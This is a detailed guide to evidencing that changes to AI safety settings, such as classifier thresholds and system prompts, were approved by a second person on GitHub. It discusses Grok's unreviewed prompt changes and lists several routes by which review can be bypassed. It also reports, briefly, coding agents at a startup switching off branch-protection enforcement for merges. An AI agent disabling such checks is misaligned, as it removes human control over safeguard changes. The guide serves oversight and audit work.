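# Proving that AI safety configuration changes were approved

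## What change records say about authors, approvers and mergers

Safeguard configuration means the settings that control an AI service's protections. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message), the thresholds of classifiers (models that score messages for harmful content), moderation rules, and the switches that turn filters on and off. Engineers can change these settings in minutes without retraining the model, and a one-line edit can weaken a protection for every user.

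Many organisations require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. Showing afterwards that this approval happened is harder than showing which account made the edit. Approvals and edits are usually recorded in different systems, and even a genuine approval can prove little if it was for an earlier version of the change or came after the change went live.

This section and later ones use an invented example. Ana and Ben work for a company that runs a chatbot. A classifier gives every request a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks any request that scores 0.70 or more. Customers have complained that the service blocks harmless chemistry questions, so Ana edits one line of a settings file to raise the threshold to 0.90. The edit will let requests that score from 0.70 to just under 0.90 reach the model. Company policy requires Ben to approve the edit before it goes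 live.

### From the edit to the live service

Ana's company keeps its settings in Git, a version control system that saves successive versions of a set of files, and hosts them on GitHub, a commercial platform built around Git. Her edit goes through six steps, and some of the names attached to those steps are more trustworthy than others.

| Step | Name in the record | Basis for the name | Where the record sits |
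|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Author and committer | Settings on the computer that made the commit | Git history |
| Push | Account that uploaded the commit | Login to the platform | Platform database |
| Pull request | Account that opened it | Login to the platform | Platform database |
| Approval | Account that submitted the review | Login to the platform | Platform database |
| Merge | Account that merged | Login to the platform | Platform database, with the resulting commit in Git history |
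| Deployment | Person or automated service that started it | Login to the deployment system | Deployment system |

When Ana commits her edit, Git creates a new revision, one exact state of the files, and gives it a hash, a string of characters computed from its content. According to the Git manual, a commit holds the identifiers of its parent commits, the author's name, email address and date, and the committer's name, email address and time. *Pro Git*, as quoted in the discussion thread *The difference between author and committer*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. They are usually the same person. If Ben rebases Ana's commit, which means replaying it on top of newer work, Git creates a new commit that lists Ana as author and Ben as committer, whether or not Ben approved the change.

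The two names also don't prove who was at the keyboard. Git takes them from variables or settings on the local machine, and the `--author` and `--date` options override the author's name and date. According to the manual, the name "has no effect on authentication". Ana could make a commit today that lists Ben as the author and last Tuesday as the author date.

The push provides stronger evidence, because Ana has to log in to upload her commit and the platform records which account sent it. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a history that links pushes, merges and branch changes to commits and "authenticated users". If Ana had put Ben's name on the commit, her own account would still appear beside the push. The platform controls this history, and until GitHub introduced the view in May 2023, anyone who wanted to see the pushes had to contact its support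 staff, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). However, a login only identifies an account, so a thief with Ana's access token can push as Ana.

Ana next opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the main branch, from which the company deploys. According to GitHub's documentation, the platform's data on a pull request include the account that opened it, the time it was opened, the target branch and the hash of the head revision, which is the latest revision in the proposal. The account that opened the pull request, the account that pushed the commits and the author named in Git may all be different.

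Ben reads the change and submits a review. According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, he can comment, approve or request changes, and only "approve" counts as an approval. For each review, the platform stores the reviewer's account, the choice, the time of submission and a field called `commit_id`, which holds the hash of one revision. That field ties Ben's approval to an exact state of the files. But according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, if software submits a review without specifying a hash, the field defaults to the most recent commit. A script acting for Ben could attach his approval to a revision that Ana pushed a second earlier and that he never opened.

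The person who then merges the pull request may be Ana, Ben or a release manager who has not read it. GitHub records the merging account, the time and the hash of the resulting commit, which is often new. An ordinary merge adds a commit that joins the two lines of work and keeps the revision Ben approved as one of its parents. A "squash" condenses the proposal into a single new commit, and a rebase replays its commits onto the main branch. After a squash or rebase, Ben's approval is recorded against one hash and the main branch has another, even if no one edited the proposal in between. Before a merge, the field that will hold the resulting commit's hash contains the hash of a temporary test merge, so data exported too early will identify a commit that never enters the main branch.

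A merged change takes effect only when a deployment system copies the merged revision to the servers. Until then, the chatbot service keeps blocking at 0.70, whatever the main branch contains. The system's deployment record should show which revision went live, where and when.

### Why Git holds the author and the platform holds the approval

The split follows from how Git identifies revisions. A commit's hash depends on its content, including the author's details, so any change produces a different commit. Ben can only approve a revision that already exists. If Ana then added his name to it, Git would compute a new hash, creating a revision that Ben had not approved. His approval therefore has to be stored outside the commit and point to it, and most teams keep it in the hosting platform's database.

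People sometimes write approvals into commit messages. Git has an option for adding lines such as "Signed-off-by", and a team could use "Approved-by" in the same way. But the person making the commit types the line and can enter anyone's name. A cryptographic signature from the approver would be far better evidence, because it can be copied along with the files and checked by anyone who trusts the approver's key.

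Without such a signature, a complete copy of the repository names the author of every change but doesn't record approvals. A company that moves to another platform may therefore keep its whole Git history but lose the reviews. An investigator who wants to know whether Ben approved the change must get the record from the platform, or from the company's export of it, and then decide how far to trust it.

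The levels in SLSA's *Source* reflect the difference in difficulty. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for judging how much trust a piece of software deserves. At Level 2, *Source* requires tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change and when. It requires review by a second person only at Level 4, the highest. An organisation can therefore reach Level 3 without any evidence that its changes were approved.

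### Two-person control

Ben's part in the example illustrates two-person control, the rule that no change takes effect on one person's decision alone. The glossary entry *two-person control*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires at least two authorised people to keep material under continuous surveillance and control, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, is less demanding. Its "dual authorization, also known as two-person control" requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before it can execute, so a colleague who approves without reading meets the catalogue's requirement but not the glossary's.

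The rule has two purposes. One is to catch honest mistakes. If Ana types 9.0 where she meant 0.90, no score can reach the threshold and the classifier blocks nothing. Anyone who understands the file will notice the error if they look. The other purpose is to stop one person from imposing a change on everybody else. SLSA says that its two-party review is for organisations that want strong guarantees against "unilateral changes that would subvert their intent", and the NIST control lists insider threats as the risk it reduces. A careful reviewer is not enough to stop a dishonest insider, who will try to avoid review altogether, so the system has to refuse the change until it has been approved.

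Two people can collude, and NIST suggests rotating approval duties among staff to make this less likely. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when an immediate response is needed. Most teams need a way to make emergency changes before normal approval, under a recorded exception, for example when a filter suddenly fails at three in the morning.

Under SLSA, either the uploader and the reviewer must be two different trusted persons, or two different trusted persons must review a change that someone else uploaded. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Because the organisation decides who is trusted, an auditor needs the list of trusted persons as it stood on the day of the change.

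### Six things to show

Evidence of two-person control over Ana's edit has to establish six things: independence, content, order, coverage, integrity and decision. These names are just convenient labels, but most of the underlying requirements appear in SLSA, some as recommendations. Any of the six can fail even when the pull request shows a green tick.

An independent approver has the authority to approve, did not write the change, and was not the last person to alter it. Suppose Ben finds a typo on Ana's branch, pushes a correction that also moves the threshold to 0.95, and then approves the pull request. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that people cannot approve their own pull requests, but Ana opened this one, so that rule alone does not stop Ben from approving a threshold that he set and nobody else has checked. Authority needs separate proof, because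 anyone who can read a repository can submit an approving review. If the repository requires approval from people with write permission, GitHub counts only their approvals.

Checking content means comparing what the approver accepted with what users got. Ben might approve a revision that sets a threshold of 0.75, and Ana might then push another commit that sets it to 0.90 and merge the pull request. Ben's approval is real and he was authorised to give it, but it is stale, because only Ana has accepted 0.90. SLSA addresses this by requiring review of the final revision, including any changes made during the review. It also limits an approval to its context, such as one branch of one repository, so Ben's approval of 0.90 for a branch that feeds a test service would not apply to the branch that feeds the public one.

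Even the right approval of the right revision may come too late. Suppose Ana loads her file onto the live servers at 10:00 to quiet the complaints, Ben approves the pull request at 14:00 and Ana merges it at 14:05. The platform correctly shows approval before merge. Only the deployment record or the server's own log shows that the change went live four hours before the approval. The dates inside the commits can't prove the order, since Ana controls them. SLSA requires agreement "prior to submission", meaning before the change enters the protected branch. For safeguard configuration that check is not enough, because what matters to users is when the setting took effect.

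Coverage is about what the approval of one change doesn't show, namely whether the rule was in force at the time and whether the setting could be altered another way. Suppose Ben properly approves 0.90, and a week later an administrator merges a revision with 0.98 on her own. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, in its edition for the self-hosted Enterprise Server 3.17, says that repository owners and administrators can merge without an approving review. Changes could also bypass review through a web console that writes thresholds straight to the servers, or through a bot, since SLSA allows an organisation to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. Under SLSA, if someone switches a control off, any revision that enters the branch meanwhile breaks the control's continuity, and the organisation must start counting again from a new revision. How platform rules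 can close these routes depends on settings, which differ between repositories.

Integrity requires that the record survives and that the people it concerns could not have altered it. GitHub does not let anyone delete a submitted review, but it does allow edits to the review's text. Ben might write "fine for the test service only" when he approves a change, then cut this to "fine" after the change causes an incident. The approval, its time and its hash would remain, but the condition would be gone from the current text. An auditor who received only a later export would have no reason to suspect that the condition ever existed. Deleting history from the repository itself is more serious, and SLSA recommends technical mechanisms that require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to act together.

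Decision, meaning that someone with authority judged the change, is the hardest of the six to establish. Ana could bury her one-line change among forty reformatted files under the title "tidy up settings", and Ben could quickly approve them all. The record would show the correct account, hash and time, but Ben would not know that he had loosened a safeguard. SLSA requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change will do, and recommends that reviews cover at least the properties that affect security, but it cannot require Ben to pay attention. Permission to write to a repository also does not establish authority over its contents, because a company may trust Ben with its code but reserve decisions about blocking thresholds for a safety team. When software submits the approval on Ben's behalf, there may have been no human judgement at all.

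### What xAI's statements let an outsider check

Outsiders rarely see these records. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unwanted behaviour in its chatbot Grok on a change that had not gone through review.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted it, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompts. This openness did get the prompt corrected quickly, but two-person control had already failed by the time the change reached the public.

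The May case was more serious. On the 14th someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. VentureBeat observed that xAI gave no names or technical detail. Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

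"Circumvented" could describe several of the failures above. An employee may have had a way to reach the live prompt without review, an administrator may have used an exemption, or a colleague may have approved an earlier text. Each failure needs a different fix, and xAI's statement does not contain enough detail to show which one occurred. An outsider could confirm that the bot misbehaved, because CNBC reproduced the answers, and could read the prompts that xAI published afterwards. But the public has only xAI's word on which account made the change, whether anyone approved it, whether a rule was in force that night and whether the promised checks now exist.

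The published prompts are still useful. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's system prompt, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not do this for their frontier systems. But a public repository proves only what a company published, and the live service may run something else. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, July 2025) pointed out that a sentence xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic answers was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating that repository by hand.

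The prompt is also only one of the settings that affect a chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected that other controls, such as further training, were responsible. That is plausible, but such tests cannot confirm it, because a chatbot with web access may also answer differently when the pages it finds have changed.

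## Setting branch rules and merge queues so that approval comes first

Ana's company can have GitHub block a merge until the right people have approved the right revision. GitHub offers two versions of this branch protection, the older branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. Several rulesets can apply to a branch at once, whereas only one branch protection rule can, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, so it is hard to know which rule counts when two match. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that anyone who can read a repository can also view its rulesets, so an auditor doesn't need administrator access to see them. The UK Health Security Agency's standard for its own software teams, *Branch protection rules*, lists rulesets as the preferred option.

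The table lists the settings in roughly the order a team would make them and shows which of the six listed items each setting supports.

| Setting | Supports | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Independence, order | Account, revision and time of each review |
| Code owners | Independence, decision | Owners file in Git, and an owner's review |
| Dismissal of stale approvals | Content | The old approval, marked as dismissed |
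| Approval of the latest push | Independence, content | The push, and another account's approval of it |
| Rules that bind administrators | Coverage | Current settings and, for rulesets, a history of edits |
| Bypass list | Coverage | Entries for standard bypasses |
| Protection of every branch that can deploy | Coverage, integrity | Branch names and patterns in each rule |

### Requiring approval from the right people

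Under a GitHub ruleset, "Require a pull request before merging" requires approval only if an administrator also sets the number of required approvals to one or more. If the number is zero, the person who opens a pull request can merge it immediately without anyone else's approval. If it is one or more, GitHub blocks the merge until that many people with write permission have approved, and it also blocks direct pushes to the branch.

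Ben can hold up a merge by choosing "request changes". If he is away, anyone with write permission can dismiss that review, so administrators should restrict who may dismiss reviews on a branch that holds safeguard configuration. Ben should also choose "request changes" whenever his consent depends on a condition. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes two changes at Bashi AI, a London startup, that an engineer approved "with one precondition". GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval, so the technical lead's account was able to merge both changes while the precondition was unmet.

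An auditor who looks at old merges needs to know that until June 2023 GitHub combined approvals from separate pull requests, so a protected branch could receive a merge from a pull request that nobody had approved (GitHub, *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023).

A required approval can come from anyone with write permission, including a colleague who knows nothing about classifiers. A code owner is a person or team whose approval GitHub requires for named files. The company lists its code owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, and an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners". Two lines would cover Ana's settings:

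```
/safeguards/   @example-co/safety
/.github/      @example-co/safety
```

The second line protects the directory that holds the CODEOWNERS file. According to its *About code owners* page, GitHub reads the version of the file on the branch the change would merge into, so Ana can't avoid the safety team's review by removing the team from the list in the same pull request that raises the threshold.

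Small mistakes in this file can remove the protection. If several lines match a file, GitHub applies only the last one. For example, if Ana's thresholds are in a `.yaml` file and someone later adds a line below these two that gives all `.yaml` files to the platform team, the safety team no longer owns the thresholds. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write permission. It lists syntax errors on the file's page and through its API, so a team can check for them automatically.

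When one line names two owners, approval from either is enough. A ruleset's "required reviewers" option, however, lets a company specify up to 15 teams and set how many approvals each must give for particular files. A threshold change could then need approval from one person in safety and another in operations. A team set to zero approvals is asked to review the change but doesn't have to approve it. UKHSA makes code owner review optional, which is reasonable for ordinary software, but it should be compulsory for safeguard configuration.

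### Keeping the approval attached to the latest text

When Ben approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff, the line-by-line difference between the proposal and the branch it would merge into. If "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed" is on and the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses his approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. Without this setting, Ana could push 0.90 after Ben approved 0.75, and his approval would still count. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could use this gap to introduce dangerous code just before a merge.

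Dismissals are routine. In under three weeks at Bashi AI, Manji counted 106 of them, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 51 cases someone had rewritten the branch's history, which removed the approved commit from the pull request. Another 29 dismissals came from commits that only brought the branch up to date with main, and just 26 came from other new commits added on top of the approved one. Reviewers approved the final revision before the merge on all but one of the 84 pull requests. Dismissed approvals stay visible in the pull request's history, so anyone who counts approvals from an export has to exclude them.

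Some teams try to avoid unnecessary dismissals. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, compares the old and new versions of a proposal and dismisses approvals only if the changes themselves differ. This saves reviewers' time, but a retained approval may be tied to an older hash than the one merged, so the team must also keep the comparison result.

The setting "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push" makes GitHub require an approval from someone other than the last person to push, so a reviewer who changes another person's request can't be the only one to approve that change. The setting doesn't dismiss older approvals, and GitHub advises teams worried about unapproved content in approved requests to use the dismissal setting. UKHSA requires both settings, and a team that handles safeguards should do the same.

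The combination is inconvenient for small teams. If Ben pushes even a spelling correction to Ana's branch, he can't approve the pull request because he pushed last, and Ana can't because she opened it, so a third person has to. Ben can avoid this by describing the correction in a comment and letting Ana make it. Manji had not tested whether GitHub treats a simple update from main as a reviewable push, so a team should try this in a spare repository before relying on the rule.

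GitLab, a rival platform, has a stricter option that stops anyone who added a commit to a merge request from approving it, even if someone else pushed last. Gerrit, a review system that Google developed, attaches each vote to one version of a change and carries it over to the next version only if the project's settings allow it.

### Administrators, bypass lists and other branches

By default, branch protection rules don't apply to repository administrators or to people with a bypass permission. The "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" setting applies the rules to both groups.

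Administrators can still edit the rule. At Bashi AI, coding agents working through the technical lead's account switched enforcement off for individual merges. A company can reduce this risk by creating its rulesets at the organisation level. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* states that nobody can edit such a ruleset from the repository's settings, so the people who merge safeguard changes don't have to be the people who control the rule.

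Rulesets handle exceptions through a bypass list. The list can include roles, teams and apps, according to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*. Since May 2026, a repository's own rulesets can also list individual users, according to GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026). Individual entries are easier to audit than teams, because an auditor has to find out who belonged to a team on the day of the change. If the list includes the write role, everyone who can edit the repository can skip the rule.

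The mode of each entry also matters:

- "Always allow" permits the account to push straight to the branch.
- "For pull requests only" requires the account to open a pull request first, which leaves a trail there and in the audit log, the platform's record of administrative and security events. The account can then merge without meeting the other conditions.
- "Exempt" skips enforcement silently. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends it for trusted, high-volume automation and contrasts it with a standard bypass, which requires a deliberate action and produces prominent audit signals.

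No account that can change safeguard configuration should be exempt. If a bot needs to skip a slow test, GitHub (2023) suggests putting the rules that nobody may skip in one ruleset with an empty bypass list, and the tests in another that lists the bot. The approval requirement belongs in the first. GitHub also shows bypasses on its Rule Insights page, and GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard* (2026) announced charts of bypasses over time and of the accounts that bypass rules most often. A chart with no bypasses is reassuring only if the bypass list has no exempt entries.

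Branch rules protect only the branches they name. If the company deploys from `main` but can also deploy urgent fixes from `release/june`, leaving `release/june` unprotected lets one person change the live threshold. The pattern `release/*` matches `release/june` but not `release/june/hotfix`, so the company needs `release/**/*` to cover deeper names. It should also restrict who can create branches with matching names, since a new branch could start from a revision that nobody has approved. Force pushes replace a branch's history and can point the branch at unapproved commits, so the company should keep GitHub's default block on force pushes to protected branches.

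Working branches that can't deploy may not need the same rules. At Bashi AI, a coding agent merged seven pull requests into such branches in 58 seconds. Six of the merges relied on approvals for a revision that was no longer the latest, but GitHub allowed them because the rules covered only main and production. When the combined change went to main, GitHub required a new approval and a passing test. Those checks are enough for the product, although an auditor who saw only the seven merges might conclude that the control had failed. The new approval covered 1,325 changed lines, and Manji notes that the record doesn't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

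### How a merge queue works

A required check is an automated test that must pass before a merge. For Ana's edit, a check might load the new settings, confirm that the threshold is between 0 and 1, and run a fixed set of harmful messages through the filters. GitHub also accepts a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral", so a green tick doesn't always mean that a test ran. Anyone with write permission can set a check's status unless the rule specifies which app must report it.

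Two changes can each pass their tests and still do harm together. Suppose another engineer, Dara, proposes to remove a list of blocked chemistry terms, because the classifier already stops those messages at 0.70. Ana's change is acceptable while the list exists, and Dara's is acceptable while the threshold stays at 0.70. If both go in, some harmful messages will pass both filters. A merge queue tests approved changes in combination before merging them. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, in an edition for the self-hosted Enterprise Server, describes steps that would work as follows here:

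1. Ben approves Ana's pull request, and someone with write permission adds it to the queue behind Dara's. On GitHub's own site they can click "Merge when ready" earlier, and GitHub adds the request once it meets the requirements.
2. GitHub creates a temporary branch that contains the latest main branch, Dara's change and Ana's change. This combination has a different hash from the revision that Ben approved.
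3. The company's test system runs the required checks on the temporary branch. Engineers have to configure it to do so, because the merge fails if no result arrives.
4. If the checks pass, GitHub merges the combination into main. If they fail because of Ana's change, GitHub removes her request, gives the reason in its timeline, and rebuilds the combinations behind it without her edit.

GitHub can also remove a request from the queue if its tests take too long, a user asks to remove it, or it no longer meets a branch rule. Requests normally merge in the order they entered. Someone can move one to the front, which makes GitHub rebuild and retest all the others.

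An investigator can use the queue's records to show that the tests passed before a change entered main. The records include the hash of the combination, the checks that ran on it, and their results and times. This evidence is weaker if "Only merge non-failing pull requests" is off, because a change that failed its own checks can then merge as part of a group, provided that the last change in the group passes. Ana's mistyped threshold of 9.0 could enter main this way if a later request in the same group happened to correct it. The option should be on for safeguard files. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* explains that administrators may also be able to merge without waiting for the queue, depending on the branch's protection settings.

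The queue adds no second approval, because no one reviews the two changes together. Ben approved Ana's change and someone else approved Dara's. If the test set has no chemistry messages that score between 0.70 and 0.90, the checks pass and the gap goes live, even though both approvals were sound. Making the safety team the code owner of both files improves the chance that one person notices the gap, but doesn't guarantee it.

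A queue does save reviewers some work. Requiring each branch to be up to date with main before it merges gives the same protection against untested combinations, but Ana would then have to update her branch whenever a colleague merged first, and each update could invalidate Ben's approval. The queue builds the combination on a separate branch and leaves her revision unchanged. For private repositories on GitHub's own site, however, merge queues are available only to organisations on the Enterprise Cloud plan.

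### Matching the approved revision to the merged one

Ben approves revision A, whose hash begins with 4c1e. The company squashes every merge, so GitHub creates a new commit, B, on main, with a hash that begins with b07d. An investigator has to show that B contains what Ben approved.

The investigator should first confirm that Ben's approval is for commit A, that A was the head revision at the time of the merge, and that nobody had dismissed the approval. The investigator can get B's hash from GitHub's record of the pull request, and should do the remaining work in a copy of the repository that includes both commits.

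If main had not moved since Ana last updated her branch, the comparison is simple. Every Git commit contains the hash of a tree, which is Git's listing of all the files and their contents. The tree's hash does not depend on the author, the date, the message or the earlier commits. The investigator runs two commands, with the real hashes in place of A and B:

```
git rev-parse A^{tree}
git rev-parse B^{tree}
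```

If both commands print the same hash, the two revisions contain identical files and differ only in their commit metadata. SLSA allows a signed statement about a revision to include this tree hash alongside the commit hash, so a team can record the match when it merges.

If Dara's change reached main first, the trees will differ even though nobody did anything wrong, because B includes her edit and A does not. The investigator then needs P, the commit immediately before B on main, and can repeat the merge:

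```
git merge-tree --write-tree P A
```

The command combines P with A and prints the hash of the resulting tree, without changing any branch. If that hash matches B's tree, B contains only main as it stood and the change that Ben approved. The result doesn't show whether Ben knew about Dara's edit.

A mismatch needs a closer look but doesn't prove tampering, since different versions of Git can occasionally merge the same files differently. The investigator can find M, the last revision that P and A have in common, and compare the changes from M to A with those from P to B. In Ana's case, both comparisons should show a single line changed from 0.70 to 0.90 in the same file. Any other changed line needs an explanation. Automatic comparison tools often ignore spaces, but spaces can alter the meaning of some settings files, so it is worth reading the text of a one-line safeguard change.

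When a queue merges several requests together, P is still the commit directly before B, not the state of main when Ana joined the queue. If a rebase produces several new commits from one proposal, B is the last of them and P is the commit before the first.

These comparisons can expose faults that approval records do not reveal. On 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue produced wrong commits when it squashed groups of more than one pull request, and later merges undid changes from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories, and GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) listed the period as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. The incident notice said that rebases were also affected, but GitHub's later account excluded them. A team that merged a stricter threshold that afternoon could have lost it minutes later when an unrelated pull request merged. The unrelated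 request would still show a valid approval, even though nobody had approved the return to the old threshold. Comparing P with B would have revealed the extra change.

The comparison is possible only if the approved commit, A, still exists. After a squash, A is not part of main's history, so a copy of main alone does not contain it. A team should therefore archive A along with the approval, or at least record its tree hash at the time of the merge.

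### Showing that a rule was in force on the day

A screenshot of the current settings shows only that GitHub requires an approval now. An administrator could have created the rule after the merge, or switched it off for ten minutes that day. Manji could read only the current branch protection settings from GitHub, and the startup's plan did not include programmatic access to the audit log. The earlier history had to come from the team's own change log and saved transcripts of its coding agents.

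Rulesets keep a better history. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*, administrators can view every change to a ruleset within the last 180 days and download its configuration at each stage. The download leaves out the bypass list, so an auditor can see that the rule required an approval but not who could bypass it. If Ana merged her edit on 10 March and an investigation began in October, GitHub would no longer show how the rule was set when she merged.

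GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* describes the Rule Insights page, which lists individual actions that passed the rules, failed them or went through because someone bypassed a rule. An entry showing that Ana's merge passed is much stronger evidence than the settings page, because GitHub tested that merge against the rules. The investigator should check that the ruleset was active at the time and not in "Evaluate" mode, in which GitHub records what would have happened but blocks nothing.

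Teams that expect questions later should export the ruleset, the bypass list and the Rule Insights entries on a schedule, and store them where repository administrators can't change them. The exports should be frequent, because a daily copy can miss a rule that was off for ten minutes. SLSA requires continuity of controls because of the same concern about gaps.

### Strict rules, delay and emergencies

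Strict rules slow changes down, but it is hard to say by how much. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours once the approval rule applied to everyone. The company also changed its tests and its merging procedure in the same weeks, and merges per week nearly tripled, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the rule.

Repeat approvals may do more harm by dulling reviewers' attention than by taking up their time. One of the startup's engineers said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". A reviewer who does this several times a day gets used to clicking and may approve just as quickly when the text has changed, so a merge queue, where the company's plan allows one, is usually better than requiring everyone to update their branches by hand. Turning off stale dismissal would also reduce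 repeat approvals, but it would remove the main protection against content changing after approval.

For emergency changes, the best option on GitHub is probably a short list of named on-call engineers who can bypass the rule only through pull requests. Each bypass is recorded, the rule still applies to everyone else, and a second person can review the change in the morning. That later review can establish that the change was reasonable but not that two people controlled it, so it should be recorded as an emergency change. Switching off the whole ruleset is worse because every other change that enters the branch in the meantime also escapes review.

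Most emergencies with safeguards call for more blocking. If harmful answers are getting through, the on-call engineer needs to lower a threshold or turn a filter on. The company could keep an emergency threshold with looser approval rules, separate from the approved threshold, and have the service apply whichever is lower. One person could then tighten the classifier at once but could not loosen it beyond the approved value. They could still block so much that the chatbot became useless, but users would notice quickly, and a colleague could reverse the change.

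## Keeping approvals as signed records

GitHub stores Ben's review, the rule that required it and the history of that rule, so an investigator who relies on those records has to trust GitHub. A digital signature reduces this dependence. Ben would sign a record of his approval with a private key that only he should hold, and anyone with the matching public key could check that his key signed that exact record. If someone changed the record later, the check would fail, whoever stored it. A signed statement about a revision or an artifact, such as who approved it, is called an attestation.

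### What a signature on a commit proves

Git lets the person who makes a commit sign it. If Ana signs hers, the signature shows that the holder of her key made that commit, with those files, that message and those names, though the names can still be false. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, a paper by Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS security conference, points out that Git also has no way to distribute keys or manage which ones to trust. The company therefore needs its own reliable list of who holds each key.

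Ana's signature doesn't show that Ben approved the change, because she signs when she commits, before he has read it. He can't add his own signature to her commit afterwards, since that would create a different commit. If Ben rebases Ana's commit and signs the result, he may only be resolving a conflict, and may still think that 0.90 is too high.

GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on correctly signed commits, but the badge can mislead. Sharma and Kancherla (2025) explain in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* that only the committer can sign a commit, even if it names someone else as author. GitHub changes the badge to "Partially Verified" only if the named author has turned on the vigilant mode setting. If Ben hasn't turned it on, Ana could name him as the author, sign with her own key and get a "Verified" badge on a commit he has never seen.

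When Ana squash-merges her pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with its own key. The signature shows that GitHub made the commit, not that Ben approved it. Sharma and Kancherla also note that an intruder who controlled the server could alter the change before GitHub signed it, and GitHub would still mark the commit "Verified".

Most valid signatures on GitHub may come from machines. Sharma and Kancherla collected 869,437 commits from the main branches of 60 popular open-source repositories, dated April 2020 to December 2024, and found that 33.27% had valid signatures. Among the 399,520 commits that weren't made by bots or through GitHub's website, only 9.65% did. In the repository of Redis, a database, excluding bot and website commits reduced the number with valid signatures from 2,784 to one.

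The signing rate for people's own commits was 28.35% in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. These figures omit signed commits that a squash had replaced, and private companies may have stricter habits than open-source projects. But they suggest that an investigator should not treat a missing signature as suspicious unless the company required one.

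*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) showed that a commit's hash does not uniquely identify its content, even when the signature is valid, so investigators should compare the content too.

### Four ways to record Ben's approval

Ben's approval needs a record of its own, outside the commit or at least distinct from Ana's signature. The table compares four options.

| Record | Who could forge it | If an intruder controls the platform | If the repository moves |
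|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed-by" line in the commit message | Whoever makes the commit | The line survives, but is still only a claim | The line moves with the Git history |
| Review record on the platform | The platform's operator, or anyone who controls Ben's account | The record is no longer reliable | The record stays behind unless someone exports it |
| Attestation signed by a service that reports the platform's record | Anyone who holds the service's key or can feed it false data | Earlier attestations remain valid, but new ones may report false approvals | The attestation remains checkable if the company copies it and keeps the service's public key |
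| Attestation signed with Ben's own key | Anyone who can use Ben's key | The signature remains valid, but the intruder could hide or delete the platform's copy | The attestation remains checkable if the company copies it and can show that the key was Ben's |

A "Reviewed-by: Ben" line in a commit message is easy to add and helps people find the right colleague to ask. But if Ana signs the commit, her signature proves only that she claimed Ben had reviewed it.

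The platform's record is better evidence, but everyone who reads it has to trust the platform's operator. Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe how a malicious platform could tell each developer that somebody else had approved a change. For example, GitHub could show Ana an approval from Ben and show Ben an approval from Dara, and neither would notice unless they compared what they saw.

A reporting service preserves the platform's record outside the platform. JFrog's *GitHub Integration for PR Merge Evidence* describes a commercial service that finds the pull requests behind a software version as it moves towards production and stores their details as signed evidence. According to JFrog's *View GitHub PR Merge Evidence*, the details include who merged the request, when they merged it, who approved it, and problems such as stale approvals.

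The service's signed copy can reveal only changes made to GitHub's record after the service signs. If the service signs at 14:01, a minute after Ben approves, its copy will reveal any change that an intruder makes to the record at 15:00. If the service waits until the company releases the new threshold on Friday, it will sign whatever GitHub reports then, including the intruder's change.

Ben's own signature is the strongest of the four, because someone who took over his GitHub account could click "approve" as him but could not forge his signature with that access alone. Yelgundhalli and colleagues discuss a takeover of this kind in an attack on Top.gg, a site that lists bots for the messaging platform Discord. The attackers took over a contributor's GitHub account, probably with stolen browser cookies, and added malicious code through GitHub's website. The contributor's signing keys do not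 seem to have leaked.

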